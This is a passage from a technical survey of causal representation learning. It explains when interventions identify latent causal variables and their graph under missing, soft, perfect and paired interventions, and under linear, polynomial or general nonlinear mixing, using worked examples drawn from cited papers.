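which has two solutions. The first, a = 0, gives the true cause, Z₂. The second, 7a = 8b, gives 8Z₁ + 7Z₂. For each candidate cause, only one combination of the latent variables is uncorrelated with it after the intervention, as the target of a perfect intervention must be. For Z₂ this is Z₁, and for 8Z₁ + 7Z₂ it is 14Z₁ − 4Z₂.

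The second pair is V = 8Z₁ + 7Z₂ and U = 14Z₁ − 4Z₂. V has variance 65 in both environments. In the observational environment, U equals 2V plus uncorrelated noise of variance 260. In the interventional environment, U is uncorrelated with V and has variance 65. So the second model also has a cause, V, and an effect, U, with a perfect intervention on the effect, and it gives the same covariance matrices of X. Exactly two models fit here, whereas infinitely many fit when the intervention on Z₁ is missing.

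The second model is easier to rule out than the earlier ones, and the analyst could do it in two ways. The first uses non-Gaussian noise. In terms of the true noise, V = 8e₁ − e₂, and the noise in U is −2e₁ − 16e₂. These two combinations are uncorrelated, but because both contain e₁ and e₂, they must be dependent if e₁ and e₂ are independent and non-Gaussian. A learner who assumes independent noise terms could therefore reject the model. This would not work against W = Z₁ + cZ₂, because that model keeps the true noise terms.

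The second way is another intervention on Z₁ with a different strength. If it sets the variance of Z₁ to 1 instead of ¼, the condition on the cause becomes a(a − 2b) = 0, and the false cause is 2Z₁ + Z₂, as in the first section. Only Z₂ satisfies both conditions. Here two perfect interventions on Z₁ can replace one on each variable, so some graphs don't require an intervention on every latent variable.

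### The same problem with a known mixing function

If the analyst knew the mixing function g, they could compute the latent variables from the measurements. Only the causal graph and its coefficients would remain unknown, and finding them would be ordinary causal discovery on observed variables.

A single missing intervention then does no harm. In the two-variable example, environment 1 alone is enough to determine the causal direction. The regression of Z₁ on Z₂ has coefficient −1 in both environments, as it should if Z₂ is the cause and the target. If the arrow were reversed, the coefficient of Z₁ in the equation for Z₂ would have to change from −½ to −⅕, and so would the variance of Z₁. These changes involve two mechanisms, so a single-node intervention, which changes only one, could not produce both.

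When two variables, A and B, are never targeted, the data may not determine the direction of the arrow between them. Suppose the graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so only one causal order is possible, and A comes immediately before B in that order. A and B then have the same parents, except that A is also a parent of B. The product of their mechanisms, p(A | shared parents) × p(B | A, shared parents), equals p(B | shared parents) × p(A | B, shared parents), which corresponds to the reversed arrow. Since no environment changes either mechanism, the graph with the arrow reversed also fits every environment.

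Such cases are why Eberhardt and colleagues' bound for observed variables is d − 1. Squires and colleagues extend this bound to the case where each measurement is one of the latent variables, in an unknown order.

In easier cases, knowing the mixing function can make interventions unnecessary. For example, when the variables are measured directly and the model is linear with independent non-Gaussian noise, LiNGAM (Shimizu et al., 2006) finds the graph from observational data alone. If the mixing function is unknown, interventions are still needed even with non-Gaussian noise, as W = Z₁ + cZ₂ shows. A missing intervention may leave some arrows backwards when the mixing function is known, but the analyst still has the right variables. When it is unknown, a recovered variable may not correspond to anything that a person could intervene on separately.

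### What incomplete coverage still secures

Squires and colleagues leave a general theory of incomplete coverage to future work, but their theorem covers one useful case. Suppose each latent variable in a group has its own perfect intervention, and the group contains all the ancestors of its members. Because the algorithm works from causes to effects, it can find the group's variables without using any untargeted ones. The directions it finds span the same space as the group's rows hᵢ. Projecting X onto these directions gives new measurements that depend only on the group, so the theorem applies to them.

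Suppose a chain Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁ has perfect interventions on Z₃ and Z₂ but none on Z₁. The analyst can recover Z₃ and Z₂ up to order and units, but recovers Z₁ only as a mixture that may also contain Z₃ and Z₂. A missing intervention on a downstream variable therefore doesn't prevent the analyst from recovering the variables upstream of it.

With noise-free measurements, the analyst can also tell when some latent variables were not targeted by any intervention, by comparing the number of latent variables with the number of distinct targets, both of which can be determined from the data. The finite-sample version of the algorithm omits this check because it assumes one environment per latent variable.

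A weaker goal is to separate the latent variables that changed from those that did not, without distinguishing the variables within either group. According to Varici and colleagues, Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2024) study how single-node and multi-node soft interventions can separate the variables without interventions from the rest in *Multi-domain causal representation learning via weak distributional invariances*. They also consider a setting in which the causal graph differs between data points. There, their method relies on the range of values that the variables take, which stays the same for the variables without interventions.

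In the two-variable example, if two interventions of different strength target Z₁, the only combination of the latent variables whose variance never changes is Z₂, so invariance correctly identifies the untargeted variable. But if the interventions are all on Z₂, the only such combination is Z₁ + Z₂. A learner looking for invariance then finds the noise term of Z₁ rather than Z₁ itself, which varies between environments because it depends on Z₂. Invariance separates targeted from untargeted variables most cleanly when no untargeted variable is a descendant of a target.

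### A soft intervention mistaken for a perfect one

Now suppose every latent variable has an intervention, but the one on Z₁ is soft. Environment 1 is as before. Environment 2 weakens the dependence of Z₁ on Z₂ from −1 to −½ and halves the noise, so Z₁ = −½Z₂ + ½e₁.

As the previous section noted, the algorithm then returns a multiple of Z₁ + ½Z₂ instead of Z₁. The same calculation in the observational environment gives Z₁ + Z₂. Each result is the combination of Z₁ and Z₂ that is independent of Z₂ in the environment where it was computed.

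As with a missing intervention, the learner could take any W = Z₁ + cZ₂ to be the second latent variable. Then W = (c − 1)Z₂ + e₁ before the intervention and W = (c − ½)Z₂ + ½e₁ after it.

| Candidate for the second latent variable | Coefficient of Z₂ before | Coefficient of Z₂ after | What the intervention would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₁ (true) | −1 | −½ | soft, weakens the dependence |
| Z₁ + ½Z₂ | −½ | 0 | perfect |
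| Z₁ + Z₂ | 0 | ½ | not allowed, adds a cause |
| Z₁ + 2Z₂ | 1 | 1½ | soft, strengthens the dependence |

The coefficient always rises by ½, so the learner can find out how much the intervention changed it, but not its level, or even whether Z₂ raises or lowers the other variable. Compared with no intervention, the soft intervention rules out only one value of c, the one for which the arrow is absent before the intervention. With that value ruled out, the learner at least knows that Z₂ is a cause of the other variable.

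An analyst who wrongly believes that the intervention was perfect will choose the second row of the table and report Z₁ + ½Z₂. The analyst would then underestimate the effect of Z₂ on Z₁ by half, because a one-unit increase in Z₂ lowers Z₁ by 1 but lowers the mixture by only ½. The result can still look like a success because the mixture has a correlation of about 0.95 with Z₁ in the observational environment.

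An analyst can't detect this mistake from the data. Both consistency checks from the two-variable example in the previous section still pass. More generally, any linear model with one soft intervention per latent variable can be rewritten as a model that explains the same data with perfect interventions only. The new latent variables are the noise terms that the targets have after their interventions. Each new variable is a combination of an old one and its parents, so the causal order still holds. After its own intervention, each new variable equals its noise term and has no parents. An analyst with one intervention per latent variable therefore has to know from outside the data, e.g., from the biology of a drug, whether the interventions are perfect.

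A second intervention on the same target partly tests whether the interventions are perfect. If the two leave different coefficients, their precision matrices differ by a matrix of rank 2 instead of rank 1, and at least one intervention must be soft. But the analyst can't tell which one from the data, because adding cZ₂ to the variable shifts all its coefficients by the same amount. The analyst must therefore perform a perfect intervention and also know that it was perfect.

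If the coefficient after the intervention is −δ, an analyst who treats the intervention as perfect reports Z₁ + δZ₂, so the error is small when little of the dependence survives. The identifiability theorems do not capture this, because under them identification fails for every nonzero δ, however small. Someone with good reason to think that an intervention removes nearly all of the dependence can still use the algorithm for perfect interventions and expect a nearly correct variable.

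### What soft interventions identify in general

One suitable soft intervention per latent variable is enough to identify the latent variables up to ancestors and to determine which are ancestors of which. Squires and colleagues prove that the ancestor relations are identifiable in linear latent models. Varici and colleagues prove both results for linear mixing with latent mechanisms of any form. The successive projections in the previous section's algorithm also work with soft interventions, and only the later step that undoes the mixtures needs perfect ones.

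The graph itself may be wrong even though the ancestors are right. Suppose Z₃ causes Z₂, and both cause Z₁:

Z₁ = Z₂ + Z₃ + e₁ in the observational environment
Z₁ = ½Z₂ + ¾Z₃ + e₁ after a soft intervention on Z₁

Setting W₂ = Z₂ + ½Z₃ and W₁ = Z₁ − ½Z₃ gives a new model in which W₁ = W₂ + e₁ before the intervention and W₁ = ½W₂ + e₁ after it. Z₃ now acts on W₁ only through W₂, so the arrow from Z₃ to Z₁ is gone. The learner knows that Z₃ is a cause of Z₁ but can't tell whether it is a direct one. Squires and colleagues show that for almost any coefficients in this graph, some chain explains the same data. Without further assumptions, one soft intervention per variable can therefore identify at most the ancestor relations in a linear model.

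Some soft interventions don't achieve even this. If an intervention changes only the noise of its target, for example by replacing Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁ with Z₁ = −Z₂ + ½e₁, the vector in the precision matrix becomes longer but keeps its direction. The difference from the observational matrix then has rank 1, as if the target had no parents, and the learner would conclude that Z₁ + Z₂ is a latent variable without parents. Squires and colleagues give an example of this kind in which the false model has no arrows. Buchholz and colleagues call such changes pure noise interventions, a term that also covers shifts in the noise's mean, and exclude them from their theorem on soft interventions. Changing the noise variance is harmless if the target has no parents.

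Both papers exclude only interventions that leave all the coefficients in proportion or unchanged, and as stated this condition is slightly too weak. Suppose Z₂ and Z₃ are independent, Z₁ = Z₂ + Z₃ + e₁, and the intervention on Z₁ halves the coefficient of Z₂ but leaves that of Z₃ alone. Then Z₁ − Z₃ equals Z₂ + e₁ before the intervention and ½Z₂ + e₁ after it. A model with Z₁ − Z₃ in place of Z₁ fits this environment, the observational one, and any environment that targets Z₂ or Z₃. In that model Z₃ is not an ancestor of anything, so the learner can't recover the true ancestors. Varici and colleagues impose a stricter condition that rules this case out. In a linear Gaussian model, it requires the intervention to change the coefficient of every parent. Perfect interventions meet it because they set every coefficient to zero.

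### Nonlinear mechanisms reveal the direct causes

In the linear model, one intervention reveals too little about the target's parents. The difference between two precision matrices has rank at most 2, so the learner can find the direction of a single parent. If the target has two or more parents, the learner sees only one combination of them, such as Z₂ + ½Z₃ in the example above, and can't tell it from a single variable.

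Nonlinear mechanisms can reveal more. Varici and colleagues study them using the score, the gradient of the log probability density. The log density of Z is a sum with one term per mechanism, so subtracting the score in an interventional environment from the observational score cancels every term except the target's. The difference therefore involves only the target and its parents. For a linear Gaussian model, this amounts to subtracting precision matrices. In other models, the difference points in different directions as Z varies, and its rank, the number of independent directions, can be as high as the number of parents plus one.

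A simple case shows where the extra directions come from. Let Z₁ = f(Z₂, Z₃) + e₁ with standard Gaussian noise, and let a perfect intervention replace Z₁ by e₁. The difference between the two scores then has these entries:

for Z₁: f
for Z₂: (Z₁ − f) × ∂f/∂Z₂
for Z₃: (Z₁ − f) × ∂f/∂Z₃

If f is linear, its derivatives are constants, so the last two entries keep a fixed ratio and the rank is 2. If f = Z₂² + Z₃², the derivatives are 2Z₂ and 2Z₃, which vary separately, so the rank is 3. Soft interventions follow the same pattern.

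Varici and colleagues prove that if the rank reaches its maximum in every environment, one soft intervention per latent variable identifies the causal graph exactly. Quadratic mechanisms can satisfy this condition. So do mechanisms that add noise to the output of a two-layer neural network with sigmoid activations, if the network's weight matrix has rank equal to the number of parents either before or after the intervention. The condition would fail, for example, if a variable responded only to the sum of two causes. The mechanisms are unobserved, so the analyst has to assume that the condition holds.

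### Which mixtures remain

Even when the graph is identifiable, some latent variables stay mixed with a parent. Each intervention's target and that target's parents form a family. If the rank is maximal, the learner can find the space spanned by the rows hᵢ of the family members. The row that recovers a latent variable must lie in the space of that variable's family and in the space of each of its children's families. If these spaces share only one direction, the variable is recovered unmixed. Jin and Syrgkanis base their algorithm for linear models on intersections of these spaces.

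For the chain Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁, the intersections are:

| Latent variable | Its own family | Families of its children | In all of these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₃ | Z₃ | Z₂, Z₃ | Z₃ |
| Z₂ | Z₂, Z₃ | Z₁, Z₂ | Z₂ |
| Z₁ | Z₁, Z₂ | no children | Z₁, Z₂ |

The estimates of Z₃ and Z₂ contain no other latent variables, but the estimate of Z₁ may still contain Z₂. Identifiability up to ancestors is weaker because it allows the estimate of Z₂ to contain Z₃ and the estimate of Z₁ to contain both Z₂ and Z₃.

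Z₂ is safe from mixing with Z₃ because the learner can detect the mixture. Suppose we replace Z₂ with W₂ = Z₂ + cZ₃. The mechanism of Z₁, which depended on Z₂, now depends on W₂ − cZ₃, so Z₁ seems to have two parents, W₂ and Z₃. A mechanism with two parents and maximal rank would respond to each separately, but this one responds to only one combination of them, so the learner can reject W₂. The same check can't detect Z₂ mixed into Z₁, because W₁ = Z₁ + cZ₂ depends on the same single parent as Z₁ and has no children whose mechanisms could reveal the mixture.

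A parent that also directly causes all of a variable's children is said to surround the variable. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2023) introduced the notion in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions*. Under the surrounded-node ambiguity, each recovered variable may still contain the parents that surround it, and nothing else. How much this improves on the ancestor ambiguity depends on the graph:

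| Graph | What may stay mixed up to ancestors | What may stay mixed under the surrounded-node ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chain: Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁ | Z₂ with Z₃; Z₁ with Z₂ and Z₃ | Z₁ with Z₂ |
| Diamond: Z₄ → Z₂ and Z₃, both → Z₁ | Z₂ with Z₄; Z₃ with Z₄; Z₁ with all others | Z₁ with Z₂ and Z₃ |
| Triangle: Z₃ → Z₂ → Z₁ and Z₃ → Z₁ | Z₂ with Z₃; Z₁ with Z₂ and Z₃ | Z₂ with Z₃; Z₁ with Z₂ and Z₃ |

In the triangle, every ancestor is a parent that surrounds its child, so nonlinearity makes the arrows identifiable but doesn't unmix any of the variables. Varici and colleagues show that the recovered variables, though mixed, still have all the conditional independences that the true graph implies. In the chain, for example, Z₁ + cZ₂ is independent of Z₃ given Z₂, just as Z₁ is.

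Adding more soft interventions does not remove the ambiguity. In the linear chain, every soft intervention on Z₁ is also a soft intervention on Z₁ + cZ₂, with all the coefficients shifted by c. More generally, Jin and Syrgkanis prove that whenever some variable has a surrounding parent, another model satisfies all the same assumptions and mixes that variable with the parent, even if every environment is a single-node soft intervention. Soft interventions can be arbitrarily close to perfect ones, but the theorem assumes that the learner doesn't know how close they are.

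A latent variable with parents but no children is always surrounded by all its parents, because it has no children that could distinguish it from them. Every graph with a causal link contains such a variable, so soft interventions alone can fully identify a latent model only if it has no causal links. An intended feature at the end of a causal chain could stay mixed with a proxy that causes it.

In linear models, the learner needs several soft interventions per target to recover the latent variables up to the surrounded-node ambiguity, because each intervention reveals only one combination of the target's parents. Jin and Syrgkanis require that the coefficients of each variable, collected over all environments, don't lie in a common hyperplane. A variable with nine parents then needs at least ten different settings of its coefficients. In the worst case, the total number of single-node soft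 interventions grows in proportion to d², compared with d for perfect interventions. Their theorem also requires independent noise terms with different distributions, at most one of them Gaussian.

The ambiguity also appears in simulations. Jin and Syrgkanis ran their algorithm on a randomly generated linear model and measured how far each estimated latent variable was from the true variable and from the nearest mixture of that variable and its surrounding parents. For variables with no surrounding parents, the two distances were equal and small. For the others, the estimate was close to some mixture but much further from the true variable.

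## Dropping linearity in the mixing, in the latent model, or in both

Camera images are not a linear function of the latent variables. When a robot arm's joint turns, the arm moves across the image, and no pixel changes in proportion to the joint angle. The latent mechanisms may also be nonlinear. The proof that one perfect intervention per latent variable is enough for identification assumes that both the mixing and the latent model are linear, because it uses the ranks of differences between precision matrices of X. Later results drop one or both assumptions, and most of them use the log density ratio between two environments instead of precision matrices.

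### The log density ratio between two environments

Let p⁰ be the density of X in the observational environment and pᵏ its density in environment k. For an observation x, the log ratio is log pᵏ(x) − log p⁰(x). It has the same value whether we compute it from the measurements or from the latent variables behind them. The mixing function g stretches some regions of space and compresses others, which changes the densities, but it changes both by the same factor, so the factor cancels. All mechanisms that the intervention left alone cancel too. If the target is Zᵢ, with mechanism pᵢ before the intervention and qᵢ after it, what remains is

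log qᵢ(zᵢ | parents of zᵢ) − log pᵢ(zᵢ | parents of zᵢ)

Without knowing g, the learner can therefore assign each observation a number that depends only on the target and its parents. One way to estimate this number is to train a classifier to tell the two environments apart. With equally many samples from each, the log-odds of the best possible classifier equal the log ratio. Buchholz and colleagues base their learning algorithm on this fact.

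*Concept Modulation Models* treats such ratios as the shared basis of many identifiability proofs. If two models fit the same data, some map turns the latent variables of one into those of the other and preserves the log ratios of all observed environments. Each proof then uses its own assumptions to show which maps can do this. If the only such maps reorder and rescale the latent variables, those variables are identifiable up to permutation and scaling.

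Some predictions don't require identification. Suppose one environment changes the mechanism of Z₁ and another changes that of Z₂. The sum of their log ratios is the log ratio of an environment with both changes. Varici and colleagues point out that a learner can use this to generate data for a combination of interventions that nobody has performed, e.g., two drugs given together, without recovering any latent variable. Zhang and colleagues had proved a similar result for polynomial mixing, but their method learns the latent variables first. The prediction is accurate only to the extent that each drug changes its own mechanism in the same way when the other is present.

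### Linear mixing with nonlinear latent mechanisms

Varici and colleagues keep the mixing linear but allow nonlinear mechanisms and non-Gaussian noise. They prove that one perfect intervention per latent variable, together with observational data, still identifies the graph and the latent variables, up to permutation and scaling. Their proof uses the gradient of the log ratio, which is the difference between two scores. This difference can be nonzero only in the coordinates of the target and its parents, as the previous section explained, and it is nonzero in all of them when the intervention is perfect.

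A nonlinear version of the two-variable example shows how the learner can use these zeros. Let Z₂ = e₂ and Z₁ = Z₂² + e₁, with standard Gaussian noise and the same mixing as before, X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂. Environment 1 cuts the variance of Z₂ to ¼, and environment 2 replaces the mechanism of Z₁ with Z₁ = e₁. Subtracting each interventional score from the observational one gives:

| Environment | Entry for Z₁ | Entry for Z₂ |
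|---|---|---|
| 1 (target Z₂) | 0 | 3Z₂ |
| 2 (target Z₁) | Z₂² | 2Z₂(Z₁ − Z₂²) |

The learner can't see this table, but can compute the score differences of X. Let gᵢ be the i-th column of the mixing matrix G, which gives the change in each measurement when Zᵢ increases by one unit. Because the mixing is linear, the table's entry for Zᵢ is the dot product of gᵢ with the score difference of X. Where the entry is zero, gᵢ is perpendicular to the score difference of X at every observation, and the learner can search for vectors with this property.

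**Finding a variable without children.** A variable without children has a nonzero entry only in its own environment. If the learner sets that environment aside, some vector is perpendicular to all the score differences in the remaining ones, whereas no such vector exists if the target of the environment set aside has children. In the example, setting aside environment 2 leaves environment 1, where the score difference of X is always a multiple of (1, 1), so (−1, 1) is perpendicular to it. Setting aside environment 1 leaves environment 2, where the score differences point in more than one direction and no vector is perpendicular to all of them. The target of environment 2 therefore has no children, and its column of G is a multiple of (−1, 1), which matches the true column g₁ = (−2, 2).

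**Working back to the causes.** The learner removes environment 2 and repeats the search among the others, each time looking for a vector outside the span of those already found. The search runs from effects to causes, the opposite order from the linear algorithm. In the example only one environment remains, so any vector not parallel to (−1, 1) works, such as (1, 0). Inverting the matrix with these two columns gives the estimates X₂ and X₁ + X₂. The second equals Z₂, and the first equals 2Z₁ − Z₂, a mixture of Z₁ and its cause Z₂. With more variables, the learner runs similar searches on smaller sets of environments to find each variable's ancestors and to ensure that each estimate mixes a variable only with its ancestors.

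**Removing the mixture.** The argument so far also works for soft interventions. A perfect intervention also makes its target independent of all variables that are not its descendants. In environment 2, the estimate X₂ has covariance −1 with the estimate of Z₂, which has variance 1 there. Adding the two estimates gives X₁ + 2X₂ = 2Z₁, which has zero covariance with the estimate of Z₂ and is Z₁ in different units. Zero covariance is weaker than independence, but it is enough here because the remaining mixture is linear.

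To find the graph, the learner computes the score differences in the coordinates of the recovered variables. In each environment, the nonzero entries correspond to the intervention target and that target's parents.

The theorem covers only mechanisms for which the target's entry and the entry of any parent are not multiples of each other. Varici and colleagues prove that this condition holds for perfect interventions on mechanisms of the form Zᵢ = f(parents) + noise, but for other mechanisms the analyst has to assume it. If the condition failed in a model with two variables, the log ratio would depend only on a combination such as Z₁ + cZ₂, and the environment would look like an intervention on a variable without parents. The theorem also requires smooth densities that are positive everywhere, so it does not apply to do-interventions.

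### Linear Gaussian latent variables with nonlinear mixing

Buchholz and colleagues make the opposite choice. They allow any mixing function that is injective and smooth, including a deep neural network, but require the latent variables to follow a linear model with Gaussian noise. The log density of a Gaussian is a quadratic function, so the log ratio between two environments is also quadratic in the latent variables. If the means are zero, it equals a constant minus half of

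zᵀ(Θₖ − Θ₀)z

where Θ₀ and Θₖ are now the precision matrices of Z. As in the linear proof, their difference has rank 1 if the target has no parents and at most rank 2 otherwise. The learner cannot compute these matrices, but can compute the log ratio for every observation.

Take the original two-variable example, with Z₁ = −Z₂ + e₁, and let the mixing be an unknown curved function. Environment 1, which cuts the variance of Z₂ to ¼, has the log ratio

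constant − 1.5Z₂²

The observations with the highest log ratio are those with Z₂ = 0. They form a surface that separates observations with positive Z₂ from those with negative Z₂. Elsewhere, the log ratio falls below its maximum by an amount proportional to Z₂², so the learner can recover Z₂ from the log ratio, up to sign and scale, however complicated g is.

Environment 2 replaces the mechanism of Z₁ with independent noise of variance ¼. Its log ratio is

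constant − 2Z₁² + ½(Z₁ + Z₂)²

which equals constant − 1.5(Z₁ − ⅓Z₂)² + ⅔Z₂². Among observations with the same value of Z₂, the highest log ratio belongs to those with Z₁ = ⅓Z₂, and the distance below it gives (Z₁ − ⅓Z₂)². The learner thus recovers Z₁ − ⅓Z₂, again up to sign and scale. This is not yet Z₁, but it is a linear combination of the true variables. The curvature of g is gone, and the linear theorem can separate Z₁ from Z₂.

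The general proof compares the true latent variables Z with those of a rival model that fits the same data. Suppose an environment targets W, a latent variable without parents in the rival model. The log ratio depends on W² in the rival model and is a quadratic form in Z in the true model. After rescaling, W² must therefore equal a quadratic form in Z plus a constant, which turns out to be zero.

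W² cannot be Z₁² + Z₂². If it were, W would equal r or −r at every point of the circle of radius r. Because W is continuous, it would have the same sign all the way round, so it would never take one of the two values. But W is Gaussian and can take any value. The same argument rules out every quadratic form of rank 2 or more. A form of rank 1 is the square of a linear combination of the latent variables. It equals r² on two parallel planes, so W can be r on one and −r on the other. W must therefore be a linear combination of the true latent variables. The proof then goes through the rival's remaining variables from causes to effects, completing the square each time as in the example.

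Together with the linear theorem, this shows that one perfect intervention per latent variable identifies the mixing function, the graph and the latent variables, up to permutation and scaling. One soft intervention per latent variable identifies the ancestor relations, provided that no intervention changes only the noise of a target with parents. The theorem is also more general than the linear one it extends because it covers interventions that only shift the mean of a variable without parents, which do not change covariance matrices. According to Buchholz and colleagues, it also applies to measurements with independent noise, because the learner can first remove the noise by a standard deconvolution argument.

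Some interventions are necessary even to reduce the ambiguity in the latent variables to a linear map. If the latent variables are two independent standard Gaussians, the learner could rotate every point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This transformation is nonlinear but does not change the distribution. Buchholz and colleagues use this example to show that d − 2 interventions can't always reduce the ambiguity to a linear map, and leave open whether d − 1 can.

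### What breaks without Gaussian latent variables

Buchholz and colleagues show with a small counterexample that their theorem fails for some other noise distributions. Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and let each of two perfect interventions widen the range of one variable to between −3 and 3. In the rival model, W₁ causes W₂:

W₁ = e₁
W₂ = W₁ + e₂

Here, too, both noise terms are uniform between −1 and 1, and each intervention makes its target uniform between −3 and 3. The intervention on W₂ also removes its dependence on W₁, while the intervention on W₁ leaves the equation for W₂ unchanged. Only one of the two models has an arrow between its latent variables, yet the rival model fits all three environments with some nonlinear mixing function.

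The rival's latent variables are (Z₁, Z₁ + Z₂) wherever Z₂ lies between −1 and 1, a region that contains every observation from the observational environment and from the intervention on Z₁. The intervention on Z₂ spreads the data uniformly over a tall rectangle, and this region is its middle third. The rival map shears the middle third into a parallelogram and deforms the top and bottom thirds to fill the rest of the rectangle, preserving area throughout. The data in that environment therefore remain uniform, as the rival model requires.

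The log ratio can't rule out the rival because it contains almost no information. It is constant where the observational data lie, since the density under the intervention on Z₁ is one third of the observational density at every point there. With Gaussian variables, the ratio depends on where an observation lies. The bounded range is probably not the only cause of the failure, since Buchholz and colleagues conjecture that unbounded noise would not be sufficient either. They expect the theorem to extend to other families, such as exponential families, but with a different proof.

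The theorem also fails for do-interventions, even when the latent variables are Gaussian. Suppose Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard Gaussians, and the two interventions set Z₁ = 0 and Z₂ = 0. The interventional data then lie on the two axes of the latent space. An alternative, nonlinear map can leave the axes unchanged and move points within the four quadrants while preserving the Gaussian density, so it fits all three environments. A perfect intervention that leaves its target random spreads the data over the whole space and so constrains the map everywhere.

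### Polynomial mixing

Do-interventions are much more useful if the mixing function is a polynomial. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) study this case in *Interventional causal representation learning* without restricting the form of the latent mechanisms.

Suppose X is a polynomial of degree p in Z, with enough different measurements that every product of latent variables up to that degree is a linear function of X. Observational data alone then determine Z up to a linear map and a shift. In a rival polynomial model with latent variables W, X has degree at most p in W. Both Zᵢ and Zᵢᵖ are linear functions of X, so they are also polynomials of degree at most p in W. If Zᵢ has degree d in W, then Zᵢᵖ has degree dp, so d must be one.

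A do-intervention holds its target at a constant value while the other latent variables continue to vary. If the others satisfy no exact linear relation, the only linear combinations that stay constant in that environment are multiples of the target. By looking for a constant combination in each environment, the learner finds every latent variable up to order, units and a shift. This argument uses only the support, i.e., the set of values that the latent variables can take, and not how often each value occurs.

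The support of the latent variables can also make soft interventions informative. Suppose the variables are bounded, and the intervention on Z₁ gives it the same range for every value of Z₂, although Z₁ may still depend on Z₂ within that range. The possible pairs (Z₁, Z₂) then fill a rectangle. Replacing Z₁ with Z₁ + cZ₂ turns the rectangle into a slanted parallelogram. The range of the new variable then changes with Z₂, so the learner can reject the mixture. This test does not work for Gaussian variables, because they and their mixtures can take any value. The result is therefore consistent with the ambiguities of soft interventions in the previous section. The range condition would fail for a robot arm if the other joints still limited how far the target joint could turn.

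Zhang and colleagues combine polynomial mixing with soft interventions and nonlinear mechanisms, and assume nothing about ranges. The learner can compare the environments in which each recovered variable's distribution changes. An intervention changes the distribution of its target and, in general, of the target's descendants. Suppose Z₂ causes Z₁ but Z₃ does not. The learner can tell Z₁ from Z₁ + cZ₃, because only the mixture changes in the environment that targets Z₃, but can't tell Z₁ from Z₁ + cZ₂, because both change in the same environments. One soft intervention per latent variable therefore identifies each latent variable only up to mixing with its ancestors.

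This comparison requires that no linear combination cancels the effect of an intervention. In the linear example, an intervention on Z₂ does not change Z₁ + Z₂ = e₁, although the sum contains both the target and its child. If instead Z₁ = Z₂² + e₁, adding a multiple of Z₂ cannot cancel the square. Zhang and colleagues therefore assume "linear interventional faithfulness". Varici and colleagues note that this assumption implies a nonlinear latent model.

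Varici and colleagues list the result of Zhang and colleagues as perfect identification when the graph is a polytree, which has at most one path between any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows. Only the graph can be perfectly identified in this case, because soft interventions alone can't separate a variable without children from its parents, as explained in the previous section.

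Buchholz and colleagues caution that the polynomial assumption can be restrictive, even though polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The identifiability argument needs at least as many measurements as the polynomial has terms, and a polynomial of degree p in d variables has (p + d)!/(p! d!) terms. With ten latent variables, a polynomial of degree three requires at least 286 measurements, and even 20,000 gene measurements would allow only degree seven.

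The other reason is robustness. If two very different mixing functions fit the data when any shape is allowed, polynomials can approximate both, so even if only one polynomial fits the data exactly, the other can fit as closely as we like. Identifiability then depends on the true function being exactly a polynomial, and on differences too small to detect in any real dataset. Buchholz and colleagues make this argument for independent latent variables, but it applies equally to the map that stirs the four quadrants. A result for polynomials therefore offers little reassurance when the mixing function is a camera or a neural network.

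Ahuja and colleagues also have a result for general mixing functions, but it requires many do-interventions on each latent variable. A single do-intervention reveals only the surface in the data on which the target has one particular value. Interventions at many different values reveal many such surfaces, and the latent variable is known approximately between them.

### Two interventions per latent variable, with nothing parametric

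Two perfect interventions on each latent variable are enough for identification even if neither the mixing function nor the mechanisms have a known form. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove this, and so do Varici and colleagues, under somewhat different conditions.

The second intervention removes the parents from the log ratio. When the learner compares a perfect intervention on Zᵢ with the observational environment, the ratio still contains the old mechanism, which depends on the parents. But if two perfect interventions give Zᵢ the densities qᵢ and q̃ᵢ, the log ratio between them is

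log qᵢ(zᵢ) − log q̃ᵢ(zᵢ)

The log ratio depends only on Zᵢ. If Zᵢ is a joint angle, two photographs with the same angle have the same log ratio, even if the rest of the arm is positioned differently.

To see why this identifies Zᵢ, we can compare the model with a rival that fits the same data and also treats the two environments as interventions on one variable, Wᵢ. The log ratio must depend only on Zᵢ in one model and only on Wᵢ in the other. Changing another latent variable Zⱼ slightly, with the rest held fixed, leaves the log ratio the same, so Wᵢ must also stay the same unless the log ratio is flat in Wᵢ at that point. If it is flat only at isolated points, Wᵢ can't depend on Zⱼ at all. Wᵢ is therefore a function of Zᵢ alone, and the learner has recovered Zᵢ up to a stretching of its axis, which, as the first section explained, is the best possible result in this setting.

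Interventional discrepancy is the condition that the log ratio is almost nowhere flat. Any two different Gaussians satisfy it, but two uniform distributions don't, because their ratio is constant wherever both are positive.

Varici and colleagues turn the argument into a search. For each candidate way of converting X back into d latent variables, the learner computes the score differences for all d pairs of environments and counts the nonzero entries. No invertible candidate can have fewer than d, and the true one has exactly d, one for each pair. Comparing the observational environment with one intervention on each variable then reveals each variable's parents, and so the graph, as in the linear case. Without observational data, the learner can still recover the latent variables, but to recover the graph Varici and colleagues also assume additive noise and a form of faithfulness, meaning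 that the causal links leave no accidental independences. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also assume faithfulness and do not need observational data.

If the pairs consist of soft interventions, both mechanisms depend on the parents, so the parents stay in the log ratio. According to Varici and colleagues, Jin and Syrgkanis show that the learner can still identify the graph, but can identify the latent variables only up to the surrounded-node ambiguity.

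The results so far assume that the interventions are coupled, meaning that the learner knows which two environments share a target. Varici and colleagues prove that observational data make this knowledge unnecessary. Suppose there are two independent latent variables, and the learner wrongly pairs each intervention on Z₁ with one on Z₂. The log ratio of each false pair depends on both Z₁ and Z₂, so both variables the learner constructs are mixtures. When the learner compares the interventions with the observational environment, each constructed variable appears to be a parent of the other. A causal graph can't contain such a loop, so the learner rejects the pairing.

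The algorithm tries every possible pairing until one works, which for ten latent variables could mean 3,628,800 attempts, each with its own search for a mixing function. The theorem therefore shows that the data contain the information, but not that this method could extract it for a large model. The theorem also needs slightly stronger conditions than the coupled version. Each variable's observational mechanism must differ sufficiently from both of its interventional ones.

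### The case of two latent variables

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that, with only two latent variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough to identify them if observational data are also available and an additional genericity condition holds. If Z₂ causes Z₁, then Z₂ has no parents, so comparing the intervention on Z₂ with the observational environment already isolates Z₂.

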